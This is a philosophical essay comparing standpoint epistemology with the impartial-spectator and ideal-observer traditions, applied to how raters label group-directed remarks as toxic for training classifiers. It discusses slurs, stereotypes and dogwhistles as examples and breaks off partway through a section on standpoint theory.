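# Standpoint Knowledge and the Impartial Spectator in Judging Harm to Affected Groups

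## What is being judged when content is called harmful

Members of a group and people outside it often disagree about whether a remark harms that group, and two philosophical traditions differ about whose judgement deserves more trust. Standpoint theorists hold that people in a targeted group can come to know things about slurs, stereotypes and similar harms that others miss. Writers in the tradition of the impartial spectator hold that a good judge has no personal stake in the case. Developers of AI systems face this issue when they decide whom to pay to mark comments as harmful or harmless.

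One such comment reads "All asians love kung fu movies." In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) showed it to people in the United States inside a short exchange, in which one person wonders whether the claim is true and another replies that kung fu movies are amazing. The Asian participants' ratings came out as "not toxic" and the other participants' as "toxic". The Asian participants may know more, because they have heard the line before, know who says it and what tends to follow, and can tell it from contempt. Or they may be partial, because they have grown used to such remarks, don't want to seem touchy, or just like the films. A stake in the matter can also lead people to see too little harm, though people tend to think of partiality as seeing too much.

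A person who does this work is a rater (or annotator), and the mark is a label. Engineers use some of the labelled comments to train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label a new comment would get, and others to test it. In-group raters identify with the group a comment is about, and out-group raters do not. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 raters and collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from in-group raters and three from out-group raters. The scale ran from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and anything above 3 counted as toxic. The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. The researchers then treated the in-group scores as the correct answers when training and testing their own classifiers. This assumes that in-group raters know more, so the classifiers' test scores cannot be evidence that they do.

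Standpoint theory came out of Marxist and feminist thought in the 1970s. It holds that a person's social position affects what they can easily come to know (situated knowledge), and that marginalised positions can give people a better chance of getting at the truth about some subjects (epistemic advantage). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* stresses that people earn a standpoint through shared political struggle and do not get one from group membership alone. So even someone who accepts standpoint theory has no reason to treat group membership reported on a recruitment form as proof of expertise.

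The rival tradition goes back to Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator is an imagined judge who is well informed, enters into the feelings of those involved and has nothing personal at stake. A detached judge who doesn't know how a remark sounds to its targets therefore fails Smith's test. Later philosophers such as Roderick Firth described an ideal observer whose reactions set the standard for correct moral judgement.

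### Four questions behind one word

To judge which raters are right, one must first know what question they are answering. Suvarna and colleagues asked raters how "toxic, offensive or harmful" a comment was to the community in question, "based on your opinion". A rater could interpret that question in at least four ways.

Asking whether a comment is harmful might mean asking whether it hurt someone. The answer is then yes if an actual person felt pain, fear or humiliation because of the comment, and that person is the best witness. An in-group rater has this authority only over their own reaction. A rater who speaks for "the community" is predicting how other people would react, probably with better information than an outsider has, but a survey could still refute the prediction. *ModelCitizens* takes its posts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements written by a language model, and uses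 a second model to write the surrounding exchanges. Nobody ever aimed these comments at anyone, so the raters could report no one's hurt but their own.

Or the rater might be saying what the comment conveys to people who know how the words are used. That depends on who talks this way, about whom, in what company, and what informed listeners gather from it, so an individual can be wrong about it. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, argues that nobody can defend a judgement about a slur by saying that this is what the word means "for me". He adds that most philosophers who write about ethnic slurs neither use them nor spend time with people who do, so their intuitions are second-hand guesses about other people's talk. The people best placed to judge include many of the targets, who have heard the words in use, as well as the people who use the words against them and scholars who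 have studied the record. Group membership is a rough sign of this knowledge, since a young member may never have come across a term that older members remember.

A third possible subject of the judgment is the comment's likely effects. *No Harm Still Foul*, an article on the ethics of slurring, lists effects that earlier theorists had in mind, such as lowering the audience's opinion of the target, distorting how people see each other, inciting violence, shocking, and causing offence. Claims about these effects are causal, so their truth depends on the difference between what happens with the comment and what would have happened without it. Someone who has lived through the spread of a joke at school may know a good deal about its effects there. But judging effects across a country or a platform requires comparisons over many cases, which neither being a target nor being disinterested provides.

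Finally, "harmful" can be a verdict that a comment wrongs someone or that it breaks a stated rule. These are different verdicts, because a platform's rule can be silly and a wrong can fall outside every rule. Whether a comment breaks a rule depends on the rule's wording and the facts of the post, and a careful reader with some training can usually tell. What makes a moral verdict true is much more contested, and ideal observer theorists appeal to an ideal judge to explain it.

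The answers to these questions can differ in either direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of a racial slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which derogates Black people even if none are present to take offence. *No Harm Still Foul* goes further and argues that slurring is wrong independently of its effects. In the opposite direction, Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, discuss an instructor who mentioned a common Mandarin filler word that sounds like an English slur. Students were outraged even though the instructor had explained beforehand which word of which language was coming. Stojnić and Lepore take no position on whether the instructor did anything wrong, but they insist that the sting was real even though no one had used a slur.

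### Where a slur gets its force

Philosophers have paid more attention to slurs than to any other kind of harmful language, but they still disagree about what makes slurs offensive. Their accounts have different implications for who can detect the offence.

Most theorists locate the contempt a slur expresses in the word's meaning. Christopher Hom and Robert May argue that applying a slur to someone amounts to asserting that the person deserves a negative moral evaluation just for belonging to the group. Others treat the contempt as something the speaker presupposes, or as an attitude that the word conventionally expresses. If any of these theories is correct, recognising a slur is part of knowing the language, and any competent speaker can do it. Members of the group would have an advantage only because they are more familiar with the word, as sailors are with nautical terms.

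Stojnić and Lepore think all such theories fail. Their example is "mudblood", the slur in the Harry Potter novels for wizards born to non-wizard parents. A speaker can call Hermione a mudblood and then say that mudbloods are wonderful and inferior to nobody. This is strange but not contradictory, unlike "John stopped smoking, but he never used to smoke". So the contempt cannot be part of the word's meaning, yet the sentence still offends. The slur also offends inside quotation marks, where a word's meaning normally has no effect. Antony (2025) accepts these criticisms and, like them, is willing to treat a slur as meaning no more than its neutral counterpart.

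Anderson and Lepore argue instead, in *Slurring Words*, that slurs are taboo words and that a speaker offends by breaking the taboo. Detecting the offence then requires knowing which words are banned, which an outsider can learn from a list. Members of the targeted group may still have a special role because, as Nunberg points out, the modern idea of a slur developed in the 1950s and 1960s alongside the doctrine that each group should decide what others may call it. But having the authority to set a rule does not make someone better at detecting when it is broken.

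Nunberg's own account traces a slur's offence to the people who use it. "Redskin" and "Indian" pick out the same people and, in Nunberg's view, have the same meaning. But "redskin" is the word used by people who look down on Native Americans, and a speaker who chooses it over the ordinary word sides with those people. As Nunberg puts it, "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use." A rater therefore needs to know who uses a word to recognise the offence. Targets often have this social knowledge, and dictionaries are slow to record it.

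Two of Nunberg's examples are less straightforward. White hipsters and hippies of the 1950s and 1960s called Black people "spades" and meant it warmly; the novelist Ken Kesey described it as a term of endearment. Many Black people found it condescending. The owners of Washington's football team, then called the Redskins, defended the name as a tribute to toughness and bravery, while its opponents found it demeaning. (Nunberg took part in this dispute as the linguistic expert for the Native Americans who petitioned against the team's trademark.) According to Nunberg, the two sides in each case agreed about what the words conveyed. Everyone knew that "spade" evoked jazz, marijuana and an easy life outside respectable society, but they disagreed about whether this was a fair picture of Black people or a reductive one. If the targets had an advantage in that argument, it came more from knowing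 the people the picture misrepresented than from their command of English.

Stojnić and Lepore propose that a slur's sting comes from its sound and spelling rather than from the word itself. Over time, the sound and spelling gather an open-ended set of bad associations, which differ between speakers and even for one speaker on different occasions. This explains the Mandarin case well. It also means that no one can be an expert on how much a given slur stings, since the sting varies from hearer to hearer. The natural way to find out is to ask many people.

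In a reply, *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, Jeshion (2025) objects that Stojnić and Lepore assume without argument that a single mechanism must explain everything. Jeshion's own theory has several mechanisms. A slur's conventional meaning explains how a speaker derogates the target, which happens whether or not anyone takes offence. Activated stereotypes, a history of oppression and the breaking of a taboo then add to the offence. Jeshion seems to be right on this narrow point, since there is no reason why a shouted slur and an innocent Mandarin syllable should upset people through the same mechanism. But the Mandarin case still shows that feeling stung is poor evidence that someone has derogated anyone. A rater who writes "this stung me" is reporting something different from a rater who writes "this expresses contempt", and readers can't tell from the label "harmful"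 which one the rater meant.

### Four remarks compared

Suppose first that a stranger posts a well-known slur under someone's photograph, with plain hostility. The person in the photograph knows whether it hurt. Nearly everybody knows what the slur conveys, its effects are unlikely to be good, and posting it is wrong on almost any moral view and against most platforms' rules. In-group and out-group raters therefore have little to disagree about. Research on labelling broadly supports this. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that raters agree more at the extremes of a hate scale, and that they reach very high agreement on collections of clear cases even with minimal instructions.

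Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt, are harder to judge. "Queer" is the standard example, and anyone can now speak of queer studies without insult, but other reclaimed words remain largely for members' use. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, adopt Jeshion's distinction between insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie inside the group, and pride reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to it. In both, what the word conveys depends heavily on who is speaking, which a rater often cannot tell from one line of text. An outsider who works from a mental list of bad words will misunderstand the usage and call a friendly greeting hateful. An insider is more likely to know the friendly use but has no better view of the speaker, which may be part of why, as Chance and colleagues report, members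 of the same group disagree widely over such posts. Even a greeting without contempt can hurt a member who remembers the word from a beating, and it breaks any platform rule that bans the word outright.

The kung fu comment contains no slur. Its literal claim is a false generalisation about a harmless taste. Hearing it once probably hurts few people, although someone who has heard it every week since childhood may feel differently, and a single comment must have almost no effect on anyone's beliefs. Whether it deserves the label "toxic" depends mostly on the standard. Suvarna and colleagues include stereotyping in their definition of toxic language, so by that definition the out-group raters were arguably right. If the standard is contempt or hurt, the in-group raters look right. Quite possibly, one side applied a rule against stereotypes while the other accurately reported that it did not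 mind the comment. If so, the two sides answered different questions. Neither side knew more than the other or was partial, and the difference in their labels is not evidence of who judges better.

The last remark, also from *ModelCitizens*, was presented as a post about Asian people and says that the best approach is "to keep them from coming here in the first place." This time the in-group ratings came out as toxic and the out-group ratings did not. Many readers see a sentence about immigration policy, while others recognize "them" and "here" as part of a familiar refrain about who counts as a foreigner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* discusses covert remarks like this alongside open slurs. It calls them dogwhistles, meaning remarks that seem innocent but carry a further message for listeners who know the code.

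Of the four remarks, this one gives the in-group raters their best claim to superior knowledge, because the raters most likely disagree about what the sentence conveys, and people targeted by coded language have reason to learn the code. Partiality could still explain the disagreement, since someone who expects hostility will also hear it in real policy talk. It is impossible to tell from the sentence alone whether the in-group raters recognized a code or heard hostility that wasn't there. Evidence from outside both groups of raters would help, such as how people who are openly hostile to Asian immigrants use such phrases among themselves.

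### The rater's own view or a fixed definition

Researchers can remove some of this confusion by deciding in advance what they want from a rater. Röttger and colleagues introduced the now standard terms for this choice. In descriptive labelling, raters give their personal views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey of opinion. In prescriptive labelling, raters set their personal views aside and apply a single definition from the researchers' written guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself. A sociologist who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. They criticise most datasets for being neither, because the people who made them never chose between the two approaches.

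In a small experiment meant to show the contrast, sixty raters were split at random into three groups of twenty, and all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

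| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the personal-view group, chance agreement is about 67%, so 73.9% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20. The control group did no better, and its members disagreed over much the same posts as the personal-view group. A one-line definition evidently left people to rely on their own opinions, and only the full guidelines changed that. This result concerns only consistency, and people can consistently apply a bad definition.

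The choice between the two kinds of labelling changes what qualifies a rater. If the question is how a post strikes you personally, anyone is qualified to answer and hardly anyone can be wrong. Sampling then matters instead of competence, because the researchers need to ask enough of the people whose feelings they want to know about. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the relevant population. By that measure, three in-group ratings are too few to establish the community's view.

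Once the definition of harmful content is fixed, the qualification for judging it seems to be careful reading. Bhandari (2023) reaches this conclusion in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, arguing that the choice of raters largely depends on the labelling method. Researchers who want a range of views should recruit people with an insider's perspective, while those with a precise codebook can employ outsiders who share none of the targets' experiences.

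Raters need more than guidelines to judge the harder remarks. Suppose the codebook has a rule against coded appeals to hatred and an exception for reclaimed slurs. A rater cannot apply either without knowing what the words convey among the people who use them, and careful reading cannot replace that knowledge. Guidelines establish which standard counts, but they establish what a remark conveys only as far as whoever wrote them foresaw the remark and explained it. Röttger and colleagues concede that guidelines cannot cover every possible post. Where guidelines have gaps, raters fall back on their own judgement.

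The people who write the guidelines also need to know the subject. They have to decide whether stereotypes count as hateful, which ones, and whether a friendly context excuses them. Röttger and colleagues warn that this process risks ignoring minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. A company that employs only outsiders to apply its codebook may therefore still depend on insiders' knowledge when the codebook is written, whether or not its writers have that knowledge.

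A later paper, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), points out that raters in prescriptive projects usually record only the final label, not the guideline behind it, and recommends that they record both. If the raters of the kung fu comment had done this, a reader could tell whether the two sides had applied different rules or had applied the same rule but understood the comment differently. It makes sense to ask which side understood the comment correctly only if they applied the same rule.

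## What the impartial spectator requires of a judge

Suppose two raters apply the same rule, which asks whether a remark wrongs the people it is about, and they disagree. One belongs to the group and the other does not. Adam Smith required an impartial judge to have nothing to gain and to look at the case from the injured person's position before reaching a verdict. People who trust the outsider more will probably say that the outsider is impartial, but having nothing to gain meets only part of Smith's standard.

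### How the spectator judges an injury

A man tells a new colleague, an Asian American who grew up in Ohio, that her English is excellent. She resents the remark and tells him so. Has he wronged her, and is her anger proportionate?

Smith observes in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that nobody can feel what another person feels. We can only imagine what we would feel in their situation. The spectator must therefore first imagine being in the woman's place, including "every little circumstance of distress" that could occur to her. The compliment suggests that she comes from somewhere else, and perhaps a dozen people have paid her the same one. If she objects, people will think her touchy.

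Next, the spectator notices whether they feel resentment. They are reacting to the woman's situation rather than copying the anger on her face, so they can resent something that the victim does not. Smith gives the example of a murder victim, on whose behalf we feel an anger that the dead cannot feel. Even if the woman had laughed off the compliment, the man might still have wronged her.

The spectator must also examine the man's motives. Smith thinks that a spectator who can fully share those motives cannot share the woman's resentment at all, however much the remark hurt her. Frazer, in *Smith contra Slote*, points out that the spectator should establish that the agent acted improperly before asking whether the sufferer's resentment is fitting. For Smith, an injury is a real hurt to particular people from motives that a spectator disapproves of.

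The man probably meant to be kind, so by this definition he has probably not injured her. But Smith holds that someone who means no harm and takes too little care still deserves some blame, though no punishment, and must make good any damage. Smith was thinking of physical accidents, but a man who has never wondered why an American's English would need praising seems careless in much the same way. He deserves mild blame and owes her an apology.

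Finally, the spectator compares the woman's resentment with their own and approves of hers only as far as the two match. Brief irritation would probably match. If she wanted the man fired, the spectator would start to sympathise with him instead. Smith thinks resentment can also be too weak, and observes that people look down on someone with too little sense of the injuries done to them.

A rater who sees one line of text can do very little of this, because the rater has to imagine both the speaker and the target. The machine-written posts in *ModelCitizens* had no human author, so a rater could not be right or wrong about the author's motives. Two raters who imagine different speakers can both follow Smith's procedure correctly and still give opposite labels.

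### Why the spectator feels less than the sufferer

Smith says that the feeling a spectator imagines is weaker than the sufferer's own, because spectators keep remembering that they themselves are safe. Resentment is weakened further because the spectator also sympathises with the person at whom it is aimed, and fear for that person dampens the anger. Sufferers want others to share their feelings, so they learn to lower those feelings to a level that spectators can reach.

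The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* gives this gap an important role in the theory. If sympathy only passed feelings from one person to another, as David Hume thought, the spectator would have nothing to compare the sufferer's feelings with and so could not judge whether they were fitting. But the gap also makes the procedure a poor way to measure hurt, because the spectator will feel less than the woman does even if she is not exaggerating. Smith accepts this difference and asks only that the two feelings harmonise. A rater who says "I imagined someone saying that to me, and it didn't bother me much" has therefore given weak evidence about how much the remark hurts.

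When the spectator's feelings don't match the sufferer's, the sufferer may be overreacting, or the spectator may have imagined the case badly. Smith observes that spectators tend to side against an angry person until they know what provoked the anger, because they can see whom it threatens but not what caused it. So an outsider who doesn't understand a complaint starts with some bias towards the accused. Smith also notes that people confide less in strangers. They tell a friend all the small circumstances of a misfortune and give an acquaintance only the outline, so the audience with the least stake tends to get the least information.

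Another of Smith's examples is love, which looks ridiculous to everyone but the lover because other people's imaginations have not "run in the same channel". A spectator could similarly fail to share the hurt caused by a remark that wears people down only through repetition. Smith thought resentment much easier to share than love, and readily felt anger for an injured friend, but that helps only if the spectator recognises the injury. Familiarity can also dull feeling. Smith notes that someone who has watched a dozen dissections and as many amputations sees later operations with indifference. Group members who are used to insults, and moderators who read them all day, may become indifferent in the same way.

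Frazer argues that the spectator must also imagine being the other person, with that person's history, culture and psychology. This is the fuller form of sympathy that Smith describes late in the book. An out-group rater might instead ask, "Would I mind if someone said that people like me all love kung fu movies?" and find that the answer is no. Frazer adds that imagining being someone very different may be hard, and that Smith never adequately explains how to do it.

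### Firth's observer and a more modest one

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth published "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer", which used the idea of a good judge to explain what moral statements mean. On this view, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer is omniscient about non-moral facts and omnipercipient, or able to imagine them all as vividly as if perceiving them. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The observer's omniscience must exclude moral facts, because an observer who already knew what was wrong could not help explain what wrongness is.

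Firth uses "disinterested" and "dispassionate" more narrowly than we do in ordinary speech. His observer has no interests that depend on reference to particular individuals, such as an interest in *my* child or *this* country, and no emotions, such as jealousy or self-love, that are directed at particular individuals as such. The observer may still want people to stop suffering.

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that Firth idealises the observer too much. Firth said that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be a partial description of God. It is then unclear how people could find out how the observer would react, or why those reactions should move them. Smith's spectator is much closer to an ordinary person. According to Sayre-McCord, in *Sentiments and Spectators*, this spectator needs only to understand accurately the situation, feelings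 and intentions of the people involved, and to have no personal stake. Smith does not require the spectator to know every distant effect of an act or to care equally about everyone it affects.

The lower standard has a serious weakness when it is used to judge slurs and stereotypes. Sayre-McCord notes that even impartial spectators, as Smith describes them, are still influenced by fashion, custom and rank, and that Smith defends some of this influence because it keeps society stable. A spectator who sympathises more readily with people of high rank will underestimate the injury done by insults to people of low rank, even with nothing to gain from the verdict.

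Smith can partly address this problem. As Sayre-McCord explains, people can morally assess their own standards. If we saw someone applauding a tyrant's unjust execution of another person, we would condemn the applauder's moral feelings, not merely note that they differ from ours. In the same way, a society can discover that its usual way of judging fails the society's own standards.

Ben-Moshe builds on this by distinguishing a society's own impartial spectator from a universal one. The societal spectator knows the facts and restrains self-interest, but may keep the society's prejudices about who counts; for example, a slaveholder can be scrupulously fair among slaveholders. The universal spectator considers everyone the action affects. Ben-Moshe describes how a person could move from the societal spectator to the universal one by learning more about people whom the society does not treat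 as equals and imagining being in their situation. These people's interests then begin to count in the person's conscience. This makes it easier to imagine being one of them, rather than just being oneself in their place, and eventually the person sees these people's interests and perspectives as equal to their own. Repeating the process with different kinds of people brings the conscience closer to the universal spectator.

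The example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered people who said that African women lacked the finer feelings of Europeans. He had lived among Africans, had slept safely in their towns behind a door of matting, and reported many instances of modesty and delicacy. The essay also asks readers to picture captives who had never seen the sea and thought their captors meant to eat them. Ben-Moshe concedes that Newton's conversion to Christianity in 1748 may explain part of the change, and that the essay does not show that he ever reached the universal spectator's position.

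Newton's example shows what kind of information the spectator needs. He was an outsider who came to judge the trade better, and he learned the facts he used against its defenders by living close to its victims. He would not have learned them from a distance. Still, one man's essay, written forty years after his conversion, is thin evidence for a psychological theory, and plenty of other captains had the same opportunities to learn.

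### Four meanings of detachment

People who ask for a detached judge may want someone who is well informed, has no stake in the outcome, is calm, or treats like cases alike. A person often has some of these qualities but not others.

Smith and Firth both require a judge to be informed. It is odd to call this detachment, since people often become informed by being close to a case. By contrast, a judge has no stake if they stand to gain or lose nothing by the verdict, and a person can meet that condition by knowing nothing about the parties.

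Neither philosopher requires a judge to be unfeeling. Smith's spectator feels indignation, and Sayre-McCord notes that Smith uses "indifferent" to mean unbiased, not insensitive. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, partly because passion gives people a motive to act. This is a reason to want moral judges to have feelings, but it doesn't show that feelings make them accurate. Anger makes a judge less accurate if it causes the judge to miss or invent something. A historian of lynching may be furious about a particular case while knowing the record thoroughly and having no stake in the case, and a company's lawyer may be calm about a case in which the company stands to lose millions.

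For Firth, consistency means reacting the same way to the same act whenever one considers it. Consistency across cases is more demanding. A rater who marks "All asians love kung fu movies" as toxic should also mark "All Italians love opera" as toxic, or be able to explain the difference. Researchers can test for this by changing the group a comment names, without needing to know the right answer. But the two comments may really differ, because stereotypes have different histories and people use them for different purposes. A rater who doesn't know those histories cannot tell which cases are alike.

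A rater who belongs to the targeted group is probably better informed about some remarks and may have a stake in the verdict. Whether membership makes a rater less calm will vary from person to person, and there is no obvious reason why it should make anyone less consistent. The complaint that a rater is "too close to it" could therefore mean that the rater would benefit from a certain verdict, is upset, or applies a double standard. Each charge requires different evidence, so the complaint needs to be specific.

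### The argument from stake

The case against affected judges usually rests on the stake they are supposed to have. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. A personal stake in a case distorts a person's judgement of it.
2. Members of a targeted group have a personal stake in cases about their group.
3. So their judgements of such cases deserve less weight than the judgements of outsiders.

Smith would accept something like premise 1. He observes that people feel a small misfortune of their own more than the ruin of a neighbour, and that no impartial spectator can go along with the preference they then give themselves. But his remedy is to correct this bias. In a passage that Sayre-McCord quotes, Smith compares self-love to eyesight. From a desk, a wide landscape seems to fill no more than a small window, and one judges its size by imagining a place equally far from the landscape and the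 room. Smith expects people to do the same in moral matters that concern themselves. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* reprints the passage in which he describes dividing himself into two persons, one of whom judges the other. Having a stake makes this harder, but anyone can attempt it, including the injured person.

How much a stake distorts judgement is an empirical question, and it could make a judge too lenient, as it may have with the kung fu comment. A stake can also make people more careful, as when they read a contract before signing it.

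Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. The woman whose English the man praised has a stake in whether he wronged her, but another Asian American who reads about the incident has a small stake at most. If a platform will use that reader's label to decide what to remove, the reader may benefit slightly from a strict rule by seeing fewer such remarks, or lose slightly by having their own jokes removed. A single label must have almost no effect on either interest.

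The best case for premise 2 is that the stake is one of loyalty. People care how others talk about their group even when they gain nothing, and Smith says, in a line Ben-Moshe quotes, that the judge should have "no particular connexion" with either party. But if sharing an identity with the target counts as a connection, so does sharing one with the speaker. A white rater who reads a white speaker's remark about Asian people may want to think well of people who talk that way, especially if the rater has said similar things. Almost nobody would be left to judge remarks about women. The people with the largest interest in a harm going unrecognised are sometimes those who profit from it, as slave owners profited from contempt for Africans.

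Firth's definition of disinterest is a better test than identity. A rater who objects to people demeaning any ethnic group has a general interest, which the ideal observer could share, while one who objects only when the group is their own has a particular interest. Membership doesn't show which kind of interest a rater has, but comparing the rater's verdicts on similar remarks about different groups would give some indication.

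Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because accuracy depends on more than bias. Statisticians measure a judge's expected squared error as the square of the bias (the average error in one direction) plus the variance (how widely the judgements scatter). When several raters make independent errors and a researcher averages their scores, the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, and the bias stays the same:

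expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of raters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders rate harm one point too high on average, with a variance of 1. Outsiders are right on average but know less, so their ratings scatter more, with a variance of 4.

| | One rater | Three raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Outsiders | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

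A single insider is a better judge than a single outsider, despite the insider's bias. With three raters on each side, the number that *ModelCitizens* used, the two panels are equally good, and with ten the outsiders are clearly better. The argument from stake is therefore stronger for large panels than for individual judges, as long as the outsiders' ignorance produces only scattered errors. But ignorance often produces a shared bias instead. If none of the outsiders knows that a phrase is a dogwhistle, they will all underrate it, and adding more outsiders won't help. So the argument also needs the premise that outsiders don't share any large error of their own, and their lack of a stake doesn't guarantee that.

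### Feminist objections to impartiality

Since the 1980s feminist philosophers have criticised the ideal of impartiality itself. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), argued that no one can adopt a point of view that belongs to nobody, and that trying to do so reduces many perspectives to one. Young thought that, in practice, a dominant group's perspective then passes for the neutral one. In content labelling this would happen if a company treated the majority's reading of a remark as objective and the targets' reading as special pleading.

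Young is surely right that this happens. But her complaint is about false claims to impartiality, and making it requires some idea of what real impartiality would be. A majority that mistakes its own perspective for everyone's has only reached the standpoint of what Ben-Moshe calls the societal spectator. The remedy is to examine the supposedly neutral judges as closely as everyone else, which the philosopher Sandra Harding later called for under the name "strong objectivity". Young's deeper claim, that nobody can be fully impartial, leaves open whether some people are more impartial than others. Impartiality can still be a useful standard if people can tell when they are getting closer to it.

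Marilyn Friedman objects to the method of imagining an impartial standpoint. She argues, in a passage quoted in Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), that people cannot reliably detect their own biases by thinking alone. Others may easily notice a covert racist or anti-Semitic bias that the person who holds it can't see. Friedman concludes that people should rely above all on dialogue.

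Kawall replies that an ideal observer theorist can accept all of this. In the theory, the ideal observer is a standard of correctness, and people need not reach their verdicts by imitating it. Kawall credits this point to Cynthia Stark, who noted that Firth never recommends such imitation. If dialogue exposes bias, anyone who wants to reach the ideal observer's verdict should talk with others.

This is a good defence of Firth, but Smith can't use all of it, because he does describe a procedure, much of which takes place in one person's imagination. He would have to answer that the spectator's imagination develops through contact with other people.

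In another passage that AdamSmithWorks reprints, Smith writes that someone who grew up alone would have no mirror in which to see their own character, and that other people's reactions provide one. Friedman could fairly ask whose reactions those are. If the people around a judge all share the judge's prejudice, their reactions won't reveal it. An outsider judging remarks about a group therefore has reason to hear objections from its members. Members have the same reason to hear objections from outsiders, since Friedman's point about hidden bias applies to everybody.

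In her 1980s essay "The Generalized and the Concrete Other", Seyla Benhabib criticised moral theories that treat other people only as having the same rights and duties as oneself. Such theories leave out each person's history, identity and needs. Benhabib argued that without those details a judge cannot tell whether two situations are alike, and so cannot apply a principle to them consistently. The out-group rater who asks "Would I mind?" makes this mistake by imagining themselves, rather than the target, in the target's situation.

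Benhabib's objection was aimed mainly at John Rawls and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, and it has less force against Smith. A spectator who takes in every circumstance of the sufferer's distress, and imagines being that person, is attending to a concrete individual. But the spectator still has to learn those circumstances. Benhabib thought the details had to come from the other people themselves, in actual conversation, and Smith gives no instructions for imagining very different people, which supports her view. Outsiders can have these conversations too, however. Margaret Urban Walker, another critic whom Kawall quotes, lists people with a special ability to find out what it is like to be someone else, including close friends, gifted counsellors and trained anthropologists. Most of them do not, or need not, belong to the group they are trying to understand.

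### What omnipercipience asks of real judges

Firth required the ideal observer to be omnipercipient because someone can know a fact without being able to picture it. He observed that we sometimes decline to judge a case because we can't adequately imagine the relevant facts. One such fact is what it is like to hear a slur from a stranger at a bus stop after years of hearing it. This is a non-moral fact, and an observer who lacked it would not be ideal. So a defender of Firth has to treat a target's experience as relevant to the verdict and as something a good judge would know.

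This doesn't make the target an ideal observer, who would also know what the speaker intended, how other members of the group took the remark, and what an unjust accusation is like for the person accused. The target has to infer all of this, as anyone else would. The observer doesn't need to have been a target, either. Kawall remarks that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, and an outsider may likewise learn to predict how a remark will strike the people it is about. But we have to observe bats to learn to predict them, and an outsider's predictions will depend on evidence from the group.

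Both traditions can therefore accept the same description of a perfect judge and still disagree about which real people come closer to it. Firth's list doesn't settle that because it assigns no weights to its items, so it provides no way to compare an outsider who has no stake but misses half the relevant facts with an insider who knows those facts but is slightly biased. Comparing them requires finding out what each knows and how far each errs.

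## What standpoint theorists say affected people know

The case for trusting insiders is that they know more about the remarks people aim at them. Standpoint theorists have spent about fifty years working out when and why this is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hegel, who thought that people understand oppression better from the slave's position than from the master's. Marx, Engels and Georg Lukács made a similar claim about workers and capitalists. As Tilton and Toole explain in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, feminists then pointed out that this analysis ignored the unpaid work of cooking, cleaning and raising children. In 1974 the sociologist Dorothy Smith argued that women's position in this division of labour gave them knowledge that sociology had neglected. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that women's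 lives provide a privileged view of male supremacy. In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within", who often worked in white homes and saw white families closely without belonging to them.

These theories all seemed to assume that everyone in the group had the same experience. Collins wrote partly in response to earlier writers who had treated women as a single group regardless of race, but Black women also differ from one another in class, sexuality and disability. Later theorists, most influentially the philosopher Alison Wylie in 2003, dealt with this problem by distinguishing what a social position gives people from what they have to work for.

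### Three claims and one that most theorists reject

*Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich 2025) discusses an example from an earlier paper by Briana Toole. Elsabeth and Janie attend classes on the top floors of a college building in Manhattan. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she has to wait for the elevator, and then for someone to open a door that has no automatic button. When the college surveys its students about access, Elsabeth lists specific improvements. Janie says things seem fine to her.

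The situated knowledge thesis is only that social position shapes and limits what people know. Elsabeth and Janie know different things because they get around the building differently, and Janie presumably knows more about the stairs. The thesis doesn't imply that either of them has better knowledge overall.

The epistemic advantage thesis ranks people, but only on some subjects. According to the thesis, marginalised people tend to be better placed than others to know how the marginalisation that affects them works. Elsabeth therefore has an advantage on the survey but not in chemistry. Because the thesis describes a tendency, one wheelchair user who had noticed nothing would not refute it.

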